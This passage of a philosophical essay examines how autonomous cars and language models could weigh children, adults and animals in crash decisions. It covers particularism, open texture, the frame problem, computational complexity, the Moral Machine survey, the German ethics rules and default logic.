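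One rule for talking to children is to answer their questions truthfully and gently. A girl of six asks her father whether her sick dog is going to die. He realises that she left the gate open on the day the dog was hit, and that she is really asking whether it is her fault. A truthful answer to the question she asked would seem to satisfy the rule, but it would miss what she needs to hear. He could add a clause about guilt to the rule, but he saw the problem without one. On McDowell's account, the father knows what to do because his character makes him see the girl's question as he does, not because he applies universal principles.

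Moral judgement could resemble seeing and still depend on rules. Generalists point out that people can see at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, although grammar has rules and few speakers could state them. McDowell has deeper support in Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who continues a series of numbers in an unexpected way. If no statement of a rule settles how to apply it, then no moral code can replace the understanding of the person applying it. But the same would then be true of "cat", "add 2" and every other concept, and a vision system that recognises cats would already have coped with one concept that can't be codified.

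McDowell's argument concerns rules that someone could state and follow. The father's brain and a trained neural network are both finite. If the brain can respond to the girl's real question without a handbook, the lack of a handbook does not rule out a machine doing the same.

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts supervenience, the thesis that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. In a sense, then, a complete table of verdicts must exist, since one could in principle list every possible situation beside its verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports general agreement that such a table would not count as a moral principle, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and would explain nothing. A car that looked up its verdicts in the table would pass any test that removed the truck and changed nothing else, even though the table would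 not identify the truck as a reason.

### Open texture: questions with no answer yet

The count of 1,048,576 is correct only if every feature has a yes or no answer. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a reason to doubt this in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In his example, a rule banning vehicles from a park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. The rule-makers wanted peace in the park, but they had not thought about toy cars, so they had not decided how much peace to give up for a child's pleasure. Hart called this feature of rules open texture and traced it to two human limits. Rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and their aims stay partly undecided until an unforeseen case requires a choice.

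Hart took the phrase "open texture" from Friedrich Waismann, who had applied it to ordinary words and used "cat" as his example. The meaning of "cat" doesn't settle whether an animal would still be a cat if it swelled to a gigantic size or came back to life after dying, because nobody ever had a reason to settle it. Open texture differs from vagueness about a known borderline. "Children aboard" is vague for a passenger of 17, and a programmer can fix that by choosing an age, but she can't choose in advance for cases she hasn't imagined.

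A judge deciding whether the rule covers the toy car asks what the rule was for, and her ruling binds later cases. In Hart's account, the rule does not dictate her choice. A machine in the same position must also choose, or pass the case to someone who can. The difficulty would exist without the machine, since people who share every value in the rule may disagree about the toy car.

### Principles that hold other things equal

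Generalists also reply that sensible principles were never meant to cover everything. W. D. Ross proposed in 1930 that duties such as gratitude always carry some weight, though another duty may outweigh them, and he offered no formula for resolving conflicts. Richard Holton adds a clause to each principle. "Lying is wrong" becomes "if an action is a lie, *and that's it*, then it is wrong", where "that's it" means that no other principle supersedes this one, given the facts. For Mark Lance and Margaret Little, a principle describes what holds in privileged or normal conditions. Lying is wrong in those conditions, but a child who bluffs at cards isn't doing anything wrong, because the principle's purpose doesn't apply in the game.

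On Holton's pattern, the rule about the cat becomes "if an animal is in the road, and that's it, stop", and the truck is one of the things that can make "that's it" false. A principle like this is more likely to be true than Floridi's bare instruction, but it is harder to apply because somebody has to check that nothing else matters. A rule program with a closed-world assumption can easily run a check, but it checks only that nothing on its list supersedes the rule.

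McKeever and Ridge make a more ambitious argument, which starts from the wise person's ability to reach good verdicts in situations she has never met. They think she could do this reliably only if a finite number of considerations can be reasons, and a finite number of enablers and defeaters affect those reasons in regular ways. Otherwise she could not use her past experience to judge the next case. Critics reply that people gain knowledge in other fields without such principles, and that even a wise person may fail when circumstances are completely new. Both objections have some force, but a more modest version of the argument still holds. If good judges do better than chance in new cases, they have learned some pattern, though it may be too large, or too much a matter of habit, for anyone to write down.

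Brad Hooker defends principles because they make a person's behaviour predictable to others. A parent who teaches a child to use a pedestrian crossing relies on drivers to stop there without weighing each case afresh. Dancy answers that people who judge case by case can be predictable too. Hooker's argument is stronger when strangers must anticipate each other quickly, since the child knows nothing about the driver except the rule drivers are supposed to follow. But his argument fits badly with the hedged principles of Holton and of Lance and Little, because each hedge that makes a principle more accurate also makes it harder for the child to know what the driver will do.

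Principles also guard against special pleading. A driver who is late for work can easily find a reason why a school's speed limit does not apply today. McKeever and Ridge think he will resist better if he adopted the principle before he was in a hurry. Dancy's remedy is to look harder at the case, but that is difficult for someone who is already looking for an excuse. Research in other fields has often found that simple rules outperform expert judgement, although a moral verdict, unlike a clinical forecast, cannot be checked against what later happens.

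### The list of features is open too

None of these replies explains how the 20 features were chosen. Floridi's example of a chess player with a gun raises this problem, since a chess program has no variable for a gun. On the road, the missing feature might be a child running after the cat. Adding a 21st feature would double the table to 2,097,152 situations. The additive scheme would need only one more number, but somebody would still have to think of the child before adding it.

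AI researchers call a version of this the frame problem, a name John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes gave it in 1969. In their version, if a program reasons by logic about what an action changes, its programmers must also state what the action leaves unchanged, such as the number of passengers when a car brakes. Logicians have since found compact ways to do this. Philosophers use the name for the wider problem of how a system can tell what is relevant without first examining everything that is not.

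Daniel Dennett illustrated the wider problem in 1984 with three robots. The first goes to fetch its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too and comes out with it. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that pulling out the wagon would not change the colour of the walls. They build a third, which sorts relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, ignoring thousands of consequences it has found to be irrelevant, when the bomb explodes.

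Learning from examples avoids part of this trouble. Training adjusts how much each part of a network's input affects the result, so the network does not have to go through irrelevant facts and reject them one by one. A language model can respond to a gun or a running child in a description even if nobody planned for either. But whoever wrote the description has already done much of the noticing. A writer who mentions a cat, a truck and two children has picked three facts from thousands, so the model does not have to discover that the colour of the truck or the song on the radio can be left out. A self-driving car receives camera images in which nobody has marked what matters. Noticing relevant facts is therefore a separate skill from weighing them, and a system may be good at weighing the features people give it but miss the one that should have decided the case.

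### What computational complexity adds

Even a machine with the right features and values may not have time to work out what to do. Computational complexity theory studies how the number of steps in a calculation grows with the size of the problem. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, applies it to moral decisions, starting with the example of a salad bar. If each ingredient has a taste score that doesn't depend on the others, a customer can look at each once and take the good ones. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may both be delicious alone and disgusting together. If any combination can taste unlike its parts, the only sure way to find the best salad from 30 ingredients is to consider all 1,073,741,823 possible salads, which takes 34 years at one per second.

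Stenseke applies the same contrast, between 21 numbers and the full table, to *plans*, which are combinations of actions. A problem of size n is tractable, in the usual technical sense, if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n². It is intractable if the number of steps grows faster than any such power, for example by doubling with each added item. It is undecidable if no algorithm can solve every instance, however long it runs.

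| What the machine must find | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| The best single action out of n, with all results known | Steps grow in proportion to n |
| The best plan of at most two actions | Steps grow as n² |
| The best plan of any length, order ignored | Steps grow as 2ⁿ |
| The best plan of any length, where order matters | Steps grow as n! (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) |
| The probability of an outcome in a network of causes | NP-hard, even for an approximate answer |
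| The best policy with a partial view and a fixed number of steps | PSPACE-complete |
| The best policy with a partial view and no end point | Undecidable |

A problem is "NP-hard" if it is at least as hard as any in a large family of puzzles whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method can solve all of these puzzles, though nobody has proved it. PSPACE-complete problems are probably harder. These limits also apply to reasoning about rules. Even in ordinary propositional logic, checking whether a set of statements can all be true together is as hard as any puzzle in that family. Researchers have built a logic of obligation and permission that allows fast reasoning, but only by restricting what it can express.

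Stenseke concludes from these results that perfect moral machines are impossible. If the usual belief about NP-hard problems is true, this is right about a machine that must find the exact best answer to every possible problem. We can infer much less from it about a particular car, because worst-case results describe the hardest instances, and small instances are easy. With four possible actions there are 15 plans, or 64 if order matters, and a computer can check 64 plans in far less than a second. Networks of causes are also easy when each event depends on only one earlier event. The difficulty arises when many factors interact, as they did with the 20 features. But a real car can brake or steer by any amount, so it has more than four possible actions, and the road changes while it calculates. Stenseke accepts that this kind of analysis offers little insight into a driverless car unless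 it starts from what that car can do.

Learning has a cost of its own, and one of the formulas in the paper gives an idea of its size. If some rule in a finite set matches the judge perfectly, the number of examples that suffices to learn from her is

n = (1/ε) × ln(H/δ)

where ε is the share of errors to tolerate, δ is the chance of doing worse than that, H is the number of rules in the set, and ln is the natural logarithm. Let both ε and δ be 5%, and let each weight be a whole number from −10 to 10. Then about 1,340 examples are enough for the 21-number scheme, about 12,900 when pairs interact, and about 82,300 with groups of three. For the full table the formula gives over 14 million, which is more than the number of situations. The guarantee holds only if the examples come from the same mix of situations that the machine will later meet, and the 5% of errors may include every case with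 a truck. It also depends on a consistent judge. A computer can find weights that fit consistent additive verdicts quickly, but if the verdicts contradict one another, finding the weights that fit them best is NP-hard.

People face the same limits. No driver compares every plan, and no parent works out all the consequences of an answer to a child. People rely on habit, experience, emotion and rules of thumb, and settle for something good enough. Many utilitarians accept this, and distinguish the standard that makes an action right from the guide a person should follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the stock market, where "buy low and sell high" defines success but "have a diversified portfolio" is better advice. Stenseke proposes a Moral Tractability Thesis, which holds that human moral thinking is limited to what minds can compute, so a theory that demands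 more is a poor guide to action. He admits that the implications for human minds are speculative. Still, anyone who argues that machines cannot be moral because ethics is intractable has to explain how people manage. If people use shortcuts, machines can use them too. In his doctoral thesis, *How to build nice robots* (2025), Stenseke argues for building moral machines from the bottom up, with close attention to the human practices they will join.

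### The argument from undecidability

*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (Passamonti, 2024) draws a much stronger conclusion from Alan Turing's work. In 1936 Turing described an abstract computer, now called a Turing machine, that can carry out any algorithm. Some programs finish and others run for ever, and Turing's work implies that no checker can predict which will happen for every program and input. If one existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite, looping for ever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stopping if the checker predicts that it will loop. The checker's prediction about this program would be wrong in either case.

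Passamonti applies the result to machines that learn their moral principles from examples.

1. A moral agent must be able to reach a new decision in all circumstances, and in time.
2. A learning machine decides by calculating whether an action has some moral property and is consistent with all its earlier commitments.
3. Because of the halting problem, no "Moral Checking Machine" can establish in advance that this calculation will always finish.
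4. So nobody can guarantee that the machine will always decide, and it is not a moral agent.

His example is a military drone on its way to destroy aircraft at an enemy base. It has learned to destroy military targets, minimise harm to bystanders and respect international law. Civilians suddenly gather beside the target, apparently as human shields. The drone begins recalculating whether to strike, but its current instruction is still to do so. If the calculation never ends, the drone will kill the civilians without having decided to.

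The conclusion about the drone does not follow from Turing's result. Turing proved that no single method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will stop. An engineer may still be able to prove that a particular program stops, and can easily do so for one that counts to ten. The proof is also easy for many learning machines. A simple network that classifies an image performs a fixed number of multiplications and additions and then stops. A language model performs a finite amount of arithmetic for each word, and its developers can limit the number of words. Passamonti stresses that nobody can read a trained network's moral knowledge, but the unreadable numbers affect which answer the network gives and need not affect how many steps it takes. He applies his conclusion to every kind of learned model and suggests that machines with hand-written principles may be more predictable.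 But it can easily be harder to predict whether those machines will halt, since a rule program that searches for a proof may never stop.

The drone's designers can also add a timer that aborts the strike if no decision arrives within, say, half a second, a simple remedy that Passamonti does not discuss. The civilians in his story are in danger because somebody made "strike" the default, and designers can correct that fault without solving the halting problem. If Passamonti replied that a machine whose timer runs out has not made a moral decision, his opening premise would be too strict for people as well. He writes that a human operator would always decide, but people freeze, and a driver with a truck behind her may still be thinking when the car reaches the cat.

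## Deciding how much children and animals count

Once a programmer has a list of relevant features, she has to decide how much each one counts. The numbers in the points scheme for braking were only an illustration. Nobody can measure how many points a cat is worth in the way an engineer can measure how much longer a car takes to stop on a wet road.

She cannot avoid the problem by leaving the number out. Suppose that braking hard is certain to save the cat, but adds one chance in 100,000 of killing a person because a driver behind may not stop in time. (The figures are invented.) A car that brakes treats the cat's life as worth at least 1/100,000 of a person's, and a car that keeps going treats it as worth no more than that. In general, the car brakes if

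w × g > h

where w is the weight of the cat's life relative to a person's, g is the amount by which braking lowers the cat's chance of dying, and h is the number of human deaths that braking adds on average. A programmer who writes "always brake for a cat" has chosen a very high w, and one who builds a car with no cat detector has set it at zero.

If w is 1/1,000, the car brakes on a quiet road, where h is 1/100,000, but keeps going when a truck is close behind and children are in the back seat, where h may be 1/10. Crash data can help the programmer estimate h, which is a question of fact, but people disagree about the value of w.

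Weights affect ordinary driving too. A car that leaves more room for a cyclist moves closer to the oncoming traffic. This changes the risk only slightly each time, but over millions of journeys, where cars position themselves will affect whether more cyclists or more passengers die. Inside Science reported that researchers call this the "statistical trolley problem", after the philosophers' puzzle about a runaway trolley that will kill one group of people or another.

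### Four disputes about the weights

The dispute about animals is mostly about how much their interests count. Almost everyone accepts that a cat can suffer, but people disagree about whether its suffering matters as much as similar suffering in a person. Hardly anyone thinks that a child's interests count for less than an adult's, but people disagree about whether a child's age should give her priority in decisions about who lives.

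Children and animals also cannot agree to a risk or complain about it afterwards. An adult who buys a driverless car accepts some danger in return for convenience. A parent may accept it for the children in the back seat, but nobody accepts it for a deer. Complaints matter because they show a manufacturer that its weights are wrong. If its cars brake too late for pedestrians, the injured people and their families will sue. The owner of a cat killed by a car may complain, but nobody complains about a hedgehog. A company that adjusts its cars in response to complaints may therefore end up giving wild animals no weight, without anyone deciding that it should.

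Special duties are a separate matter. In Floridi's example the children are *yours*, and most parents think they should save their own child before a stranger's. The philosopher Bernard Williams said that a man who needs a general principle to justify saving his wife rather than a stranger has "one thought too many". Many people feel something similar about their own dog. A car has no children, but it could act for the family that owns it, as a babysitter does. A babysitter may look after the children in her care first, but she may not push another child into the road to protect them. This suggests that a car may take special care of its passengers but may not transfer their danger to someone outside. Manufacturers have a further reason for restraint, because if every car favoured its own passengers, each family would be safer in its own car but less safe near everyone else's.

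### The Moral Machine experiment

In June 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere opened a website, the Moral Machine, to find out how much weight the public would give to different lives. In each case, a driverless car is about to crash and cannot save everyone. Visitors see one picture of the car staying on course and another of it swerving, and click on the outcome they prefer. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

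Each outcome kills one group of one to five characters and spares another. The 20 characters include a baby in a pushchair, a girl, a boy, a pregnant woman, doctors, athletes, an old man and woman, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Awad and colleagues presented the dilemmas in sessions of 13. One was completely random, and the other 12 tested six factors, with two dilemmas for each: species, age, gender, fitness, social status and the number of characters. The software also varied whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. These nine factors gave about 26 million possible dilemmas.

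For each factor, the researchers calculated how much more often people spared characters with one feature than characters with the other, averaged over the other factors, so they did not need a verdict on every dilemma. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing old ones. Since one of the two groups always survives, people spared the young group about three times in four.

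The preference for people over pets was the strongest of the nine, ahead of those for saving more lives and for saving the young. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* ranks the other six, from strongest to weakest, as preferences for people who obey the law, people of high status, people of healthy weight, women, pedestrians, and keeping the car on its course.

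Awad and colleagues also compared each character with an ordinary adult. Visitors most often spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman, and the girl's chance of surviving was 0.15 higher than an adult's. They spared the cat least often, then the criminal, then the dog. Because this ranking compares each character with an adult, it does not show that people would spare the dog if they had to choose between it and the criminal. It does suggest that the general preference for people is not a bright line, a rule that people apply without weighing anything else.

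The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each fell into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one includes Latin American countries and France. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one, which also had a much weaker preference for people over pets. A manufacturer that followed these results would give a cat more weight in France than in Japan. Differences between individuals mattered less. Among the 492,921 people who answered questions about themselves, none of the nine preferences reversed with age, education, gender, income, politics or religion.

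### Objections to using the survey as a guide

A survey can show which weights people prefer, but not whether those weights are right. *How does the method change what we measure* says such studies can supply starting values for a model and reveal where people's intuitions conflict with regulations, but are not a blueprint for cars. *Goodness behind a wheel* mentions a "hybrid" approach, in which researchers combine the public's intuitions with expert judgement. Awad and his colleagues say that policymakers need not do what the public wants, though they warn of a strong backlash when a driverless car sacrifices a child.

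The respondents were also self-selected. Anyone with an internet connection could take part, and Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their samples may not represent each country. Young children might also have answered differently. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), Wilks, Caviola and colleagues found that children aged five to nine often chose to save several dogs over one person, and that most chose to save ten pigs over one person. Almost all adults chose one person over even 100 dogs or pigs. This suggests that people acquire much of their preference for humans as they grow up, though it doesn't show that the children are right.

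The dilemmas also leave out most of what a real car has to deal with. Every character is certain to die if the car hits it, and the car always knows who is a child. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* found that people were more willing to save pedestrians when the pedestrians' risk of injury was higher. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reports that respondents in another survey wanted the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, even when a different action would have produced more well-being. The Moral Machine did not test special duties to family either, because none of the characters was the visitor's own child. The researchers' earlier work had found that family ties made little difference, but only among Americans.

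Averaging causes a further problem, because a feature whose effect changes direction from case to case can have an average effect of zero. The millions of answers might contain evidence of such interactions, but a programmer who programmed a car with only the nine averages would lose it.

The most damaging objection is that the Moral Machine makes visitors kill either the child or the old man, so a visitor who thinks a car should ignore age cannot say so. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked people in the United States and Britain about one factor at a time. When 1,129 people had only two options, such as saving children or saving the elderly, their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. Another 1,223 people could also choose to treat both groups equally. About 80% chose equal treatment for children and the elderly, and 97.9% chose it for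 men and women, although 87.7% of those who had to choose between men and women had saved the women. In a later study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans which of two cars they would allow on the road, and 89.9% chose the one that ignored personal features such as age, gender and status.

The Moral Machine's researchers replied that the wording had influenced these answers. The first two options mentioned killing, whereas the third mentioned only treating lives equally. They pointed out that one could describe the same policy as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. The researchers also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who had set sliders to show how much each factor should matter. Visitors could choose equal treatment by setting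 a slider to its midpoint, but most answers still favoured the young. However, each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced the final setting.

The two methods give similar results for some factors but different results for age. Treating 0.49 as the public's settled view of children is therefore risky, since many people will accept equal treatment if offered it. There is less reason to doubt the finding about animals, which the slider results confirmed and which Bigman and Gray did not test.

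### The German and European rules

In Germany, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) drew up 20 rules for automated cars. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired the commission, whose members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, car-makers and a Catholic bishop. Three of the rules deal with the choice between victims.

- Rule 7 gives human life top priority. If a car can prevent injury to a person only by harming an animal or damaging property, its makers must program it to accept the harm or damage.
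- Rule 8 says that a choice between one human life and another depends too much on the situation for anyone to standardise it or program it beyond ethical question.
- Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, though it allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries. People who create a risk by travelling must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

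The commission knew that Rule 7 would sometimes give the wrong answer. Its examples were property damage that makes a tanker spill oil or cuts off a city's power, either of which could hurt people later. It adopted the rule anyway because engineers could implement it and it would prevent most harm in most cases. It is reasonable to use a rule with exceptions this way, as long as nobody mistakes it for a complete account of what is right.

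The commission used compulsory vaccination to explain how a car could minimise casualties without violating anyone's dignity. A vaccine may harm a few people, but nobody knows beforehand who they will be, and it lowers the risk for everyone. Similarly, programming that reduces every road user's risk equally is in everyone's interest, including the people it later fails to save. This shared interest is the usual substitute for consent. It works for a child, who benefits from safer roads even though she cannot consent, but not for a cat, which takes on extra risk for people's benefit under Rule 7 and gains nothing from the existence of cars.

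The commission could not agree on cases where several people are already in danger and the car can save only some of them. It refused to let a car sacrifice one person to rescue others.

Germany wrote part of this into law in 2021, when parliament added a section on autonomous vehicles to the Road Traffic Act, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). The accident-avoidance system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If it cannot avoid harming one thing or another, it must consider the importance of each, giving human *life* the highest priority. If it must endanger one human life or another, it may not give either more weight because of personal features. The law is narrower than Rule 7, which puts preventing any injury to a person above protecting an animal, so it does not settle whether a passenger's bruised shoulder outweighs a dog's life.

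The European Commission's expert group was chaired by Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the researchers behind the Moral Machine. In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), the group noted that earlier groups had rejected age and gender as factors in programming for crashes. It thought it might be impossible to regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash. It suggested instead judging the car by how it has distributed risk all along, with the aim of making roads safer and protecting different kinds of road user more equally. The group also held that people ought to protect the welfare of other living beings, but it did not say how much that welfare should count against a person's.

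The experts' recommendation on vulnerable road users is the most useful for children. Under it, a car may have to behave differently around pedestrians or cyclists so that they are as safe as everyone else, and Bonnefon and colleagues count children among the most vulnerable people on the road. Under the German rules, cars should also drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable people. A car may therefore slow down near a playground because children run into the road without looking. This accounts for children being less able to protect themselves, without treating a child's life as worth more than an adult's.

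### A girl and an old man

Suppose a car's brakes fail on a narrow street. An eight-year-old girl is crossing in its lane and a 75-year-old man in the next. The car has no passengers, both people are crossing legally, and whoever it hits will die. The table compares a car that follows the survey respondents' preference for sparing the young with one that follows the German rules and stays in its lane unless it has a permitted reason to swerve.

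| Source of the weights | Girl ahead, man in the next lane | Man ahead, girl in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine survey | Swerve, and the man dies | Stay, and the man dies |
| German rules, with staying in lane as the default | Stay, and the girl dies | Stay, and the man dies |

The two cars do opposite things when the girl is ahead. The German rules prohibit the car from using the one fact that distinguishes the man from the girl, and the ban on offsetting victims also counts against steering into him. The car therefore follows its default and kills the girl because of where she is standing, not because the rules favor the man.

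An examiner testing the two cars for moral competence would first have to decide how much age should count. If the two people swap places, the survey car changes direction and the German car does not. An examiner who thinks age is relevant will fault the German car for ignoring it, while one who thinks age is irrelevant will call the survey car biased.

One argument for counting age appeals to the years each person stands to lose. If the girl could expect another 75 years and the man another 11, she would lose nearly seven times as many. Another, the "fair innings" argument, holds that everyone should have the chance to live a normal span, perhaps 70 years, and that anyone who already has done so has a weaker claim. Both arguments favour the girl over the man. But a woman of 40 has not had her fair innings either, so only the first argument favours the girl over her. The survey's respondents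 also favoured a girl over an ordinary adult, which fits better with counting years than with fair innings.

A common reply is that choosing by age is no better than choosing by race or gender. In his work on health care, the philosopher Norman Daniels points out that age is different, because people normally keep the same race all their lives but everyone who lives long enough is both young and old. A rule that favours the young could therefore treat everyone equally over a whole life. Under the German commission's comparison with vaccination, the programming must lower every road user's risk equally. An age rule fails this test on any given day but might pass it over a lifetime. It would still be unfair to the man who is 75 now, because he had no such priority when he was eight.

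The ban on using age is easier to defend as a rule for manufacturers than as a claim about what matters morally. If a regulator allows cars to rank people by age, manufacturers will ask to use health and disability next, and a car may misjudge someone's age. Even someone who would save the girl if they were driving has good reasons to support a strict ban.

### A cat, a deer and an insect

Philosophers disagree more deeply about animals than about age. Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) defends equal consideration, the view that similar interests count equally regardless of species, so the same amount of pain is equally bad in a cat and a child. Singer does not conclude that all lives have equal value, because a being that makes plans for its future may lose more by dying. Tom Regan, who thought that animals have rights, reached a similar result in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983).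 He imagined four people and a dog in a lifeboat that will sink unless one of them goes overboard. He chose the dog, because he thought any of the people would lose more by dying.

On a graded view, animals count for their own sake but less than people do. Shelly Kagan defends such a view in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019). He argues that a being's status depends on its mental capacities, so the same pain matters less in a cat than in a person, and less still in a fish. This view has difficulty with newborn babies, who have fewer of these capacities than an adult dog. Kagan answers that what a being could have become also matters. Others avoid the difficulty by putting humans first whatever their capacities. The German commission did this, accepting that animals are sentient and deserve protection but denying that they can have the same status as people.

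| Position | Cat | Deer | Insect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal consideration | Brake, even at some risk of bruising the passengers, but not if a person may well die | Brake, but do not swerve into a tree | Count whatever it can feel, multiplied by the chance that it feels anything |
| Graded status | Brake if the risk to people is very small | Brake, but do not swerve into a tree | Give it almost no weight |
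| Humans first | Brake only if this does not endanger people | Brake, because hitting a deer endangers people | Ignore it |

Under all three positions, the car in Floridi's example should keep going, because a truck at 70 mph could kill the children. People can agree about that case without settling the status of cats. They disagree when the risk to people is slight. A supporter of equal consideration may think it reasonable to jolt the passengers to save a cat, but Rule 7 would not allow this if the jolt injured someone.

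An animal's moral status need not decide what the car does. A deer is heavy enough to come through the windscreen, so even someone who thinks the deer doesn't matter morally has a reason to brake.

If an insect counts one billionth as much as a person, and braking adds one chance in 100,000 of a human death, the car should brake only for more than 10,000 insects. A driver will rarely meet that many in one place, but a fleet of cars may kill far more over a summer. Anyone who thinks insects count should therefore give speeds and routes priority over emergency braking.

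Under a strict rule of humans first, no animal can ever outweigh any risk to a person. Braking nearly always adds some danger to people, if only one chance in a billion, so the car would almost never brake for a cat, even on an empty road at night. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving wanted cars to protect highly developed animals at the expense of property when the cars could rule out injury to people, but on a public road they can seldom rule it out completely. A designer would have to choose a risk to people small enough to ignore, which means giving the cat some weight against human safety.

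### How language models weigh animals

A language model learns how to treat animals from human-written text and later training, not from a value of w that someone enters, so researchers have to infer w from what the model writes. Much of this research looks for *speciesism*, which means giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. In *Speciesist Language and Nonhuman Animal Bias in English Masked Language Models* (2022), Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki studied models that fill in a missing word. Using the names of 46 animals, they found that the models tended to associate harmful words with animals. This is evidence about the language in the training text, but it doesn't show what a model would decide when an animal and a person are both in danger.

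In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2024) tested this more directly by giving GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 dilemmas like those on the website. The models' answers broadly matched the public's preferences for saving people over pets and for saving more lives, though PaLM 2's and Llama 2's answers differed from people's in other ways.

Most harm to animals does not come from that kind of choice. A person is more likely to ask a model how to get rid of mice or keep a rabbit in a small flat. *What Do Large Language Models Say About Animals?* (2025), by Kanepajs, Basu and colleagues, introduces AnimalHarmBench, a test with 1,850 questions from Reddit and 2,500 artificial ones, which combine 50 kinds of animal with 50 situations. Language models marked the answers by whether they were likely to increase or reduce harm to animals, and the researchers corrected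 for the models' tendency to favour their own answers. The scores differed significantly between models and between kinds of animal. But a model that marks answers has to weigh the animal's interests against the person's convenience, so the scores depend partly on how much weight it gives to each, which nobody has justified.

*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people. On a test of 1,003 items, the models reliably recognised speciesist statements, which shows some analytical competence in Lazar's terms, but they rarely condemned them. When asked about their attitudes, the models expressed slightly less speciesism than people did, yet they were more likely to save one human over several animals. They also often wrote justifications for harming farmed animals but refused to do so for other animals. A pig and a dog have similar capacities to suffer,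 so this difference probably reflects human customs more than any consistent view of moral status.

When the researchers described a human and an animal with equal mental capacities, the models showed no preference between them. If the animal was more capable, they tended to save the animal. The researchers tentatively suggest that the models may be weighing mental capacity rather than species. That would be close to a graded view without Kagan's addition about what a being could have become, and it could put a newborn baby below an adult dog. A model that always saves an ordinary adult over a dog may do so because the adult has greater mental capacity, which would not protect a baby. A designer who wants a car to put humans first should therefore test it with babies as well as adults.

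## Writing the decision as rules with exceptions

A designer who wants a car to prioritize any child over any cat can write this as a rule instead of relying on the car to learn it. Top-down design turns such principles into a program in four steps.

1. Choose the principles, such as "protect people" and "spare animals when this does not endanger people".
2. Define the features they refer to in terms that the car's sensors can report. A truck might count as "close behind" if it is less than two seconds away.
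3. Rank the principles or state exceptions, so that the program has an answer when two of them conflict.
4. Decide what the car does when no rule applies.

Misselhorn points out that one of the main difficulties is getting from abstract principles to particular cases. A utilitarian program, which aims for the best overall consequences, needs a cut-off for how many consequences it considers, because the consequences of an action have no natural end. A program based on duties may need forms of logical inference for which no algorithm can always reach an answer.

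Programmers can easily forget to specify the fallback, but a car always does something, even if it only continues at the same speed. Stopping is not always a safe fallback, since a truck may be close behind.

### The cat case in a logic of defaults

In ordinary logic, adding a fact never removes a conclusion. If "there is a cat ahead" proves "brake", it still does after we add the fact that a truck has appeared. A programmer who uses ordinary logic must therefore write every exception into the rule, which is how Floridi's list of "unless" clauses begins.

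Raymond Reiter published an alternative in 1980, called default logic. A default is a rule that holds unless something defeats it, and Reiter wrote it in the form

A : B / C

A default rule has the form "if A holds, and B is consistent with everything else we have concluded, conclude C". In the rule about the cat, A is "an animal is ahead", and B and C are both "brake hard". The philosopher John Horty later used defaults with priorities to explain how reasons for action work. Three such defaults cover the cat case.

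- Cat rule: if an animal is ahead, brake hard.
- Truck rule: if a truck is close behind, do not brake hard.
- Child rule: if the object ahead may be a child, brake hard.

The word "hard" matters because if the cat rule required only braking, the car could obey both it and the truck rule by braking gently. The rules conflict only when gentle braking won't stop the car in time, so we assume that it won't.

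When a cat is ahead and a truck is behind, Reiter's logic allows two consistent sets of conclusions, one in which the car brakes hard and one in which it does not. The logic doesn't rank one above the other, so the programmer adds priorities, placing the child rule above the truck rule and the truck rule above the cat rule. The program finds every rule whose condition holds, discards any that conflict with a higher-ranked one, and acts on the rest.

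| Facts | Rules that apply | What defeats what | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal ahead | Cat | Nothing | Brake hard |
| Animal ahead, truck close behind | Cat, truck | Truck rule defeats cat rule | Do not brake hard |
| Object ahead looks like an animal but may be a child, truck close behind | Cat, truck, child | Child rule defeats truck rule | Brake hard |

Each added fact reverses the decision, even though the rules stay the same. The programmer can add the child rule later without rewriting the other two, as long as she ranks it against them.

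She can also write a rule that cancels another one. If the truck is already braking hard, its closeness matters much less, so a further rule could switch off the truck rule. The cat rule would then apply again, and the car would brake for the cat. Like the cat's pain in the example of the laughing child, the truck's braking removes the weight of a reason instead of outweighing it.

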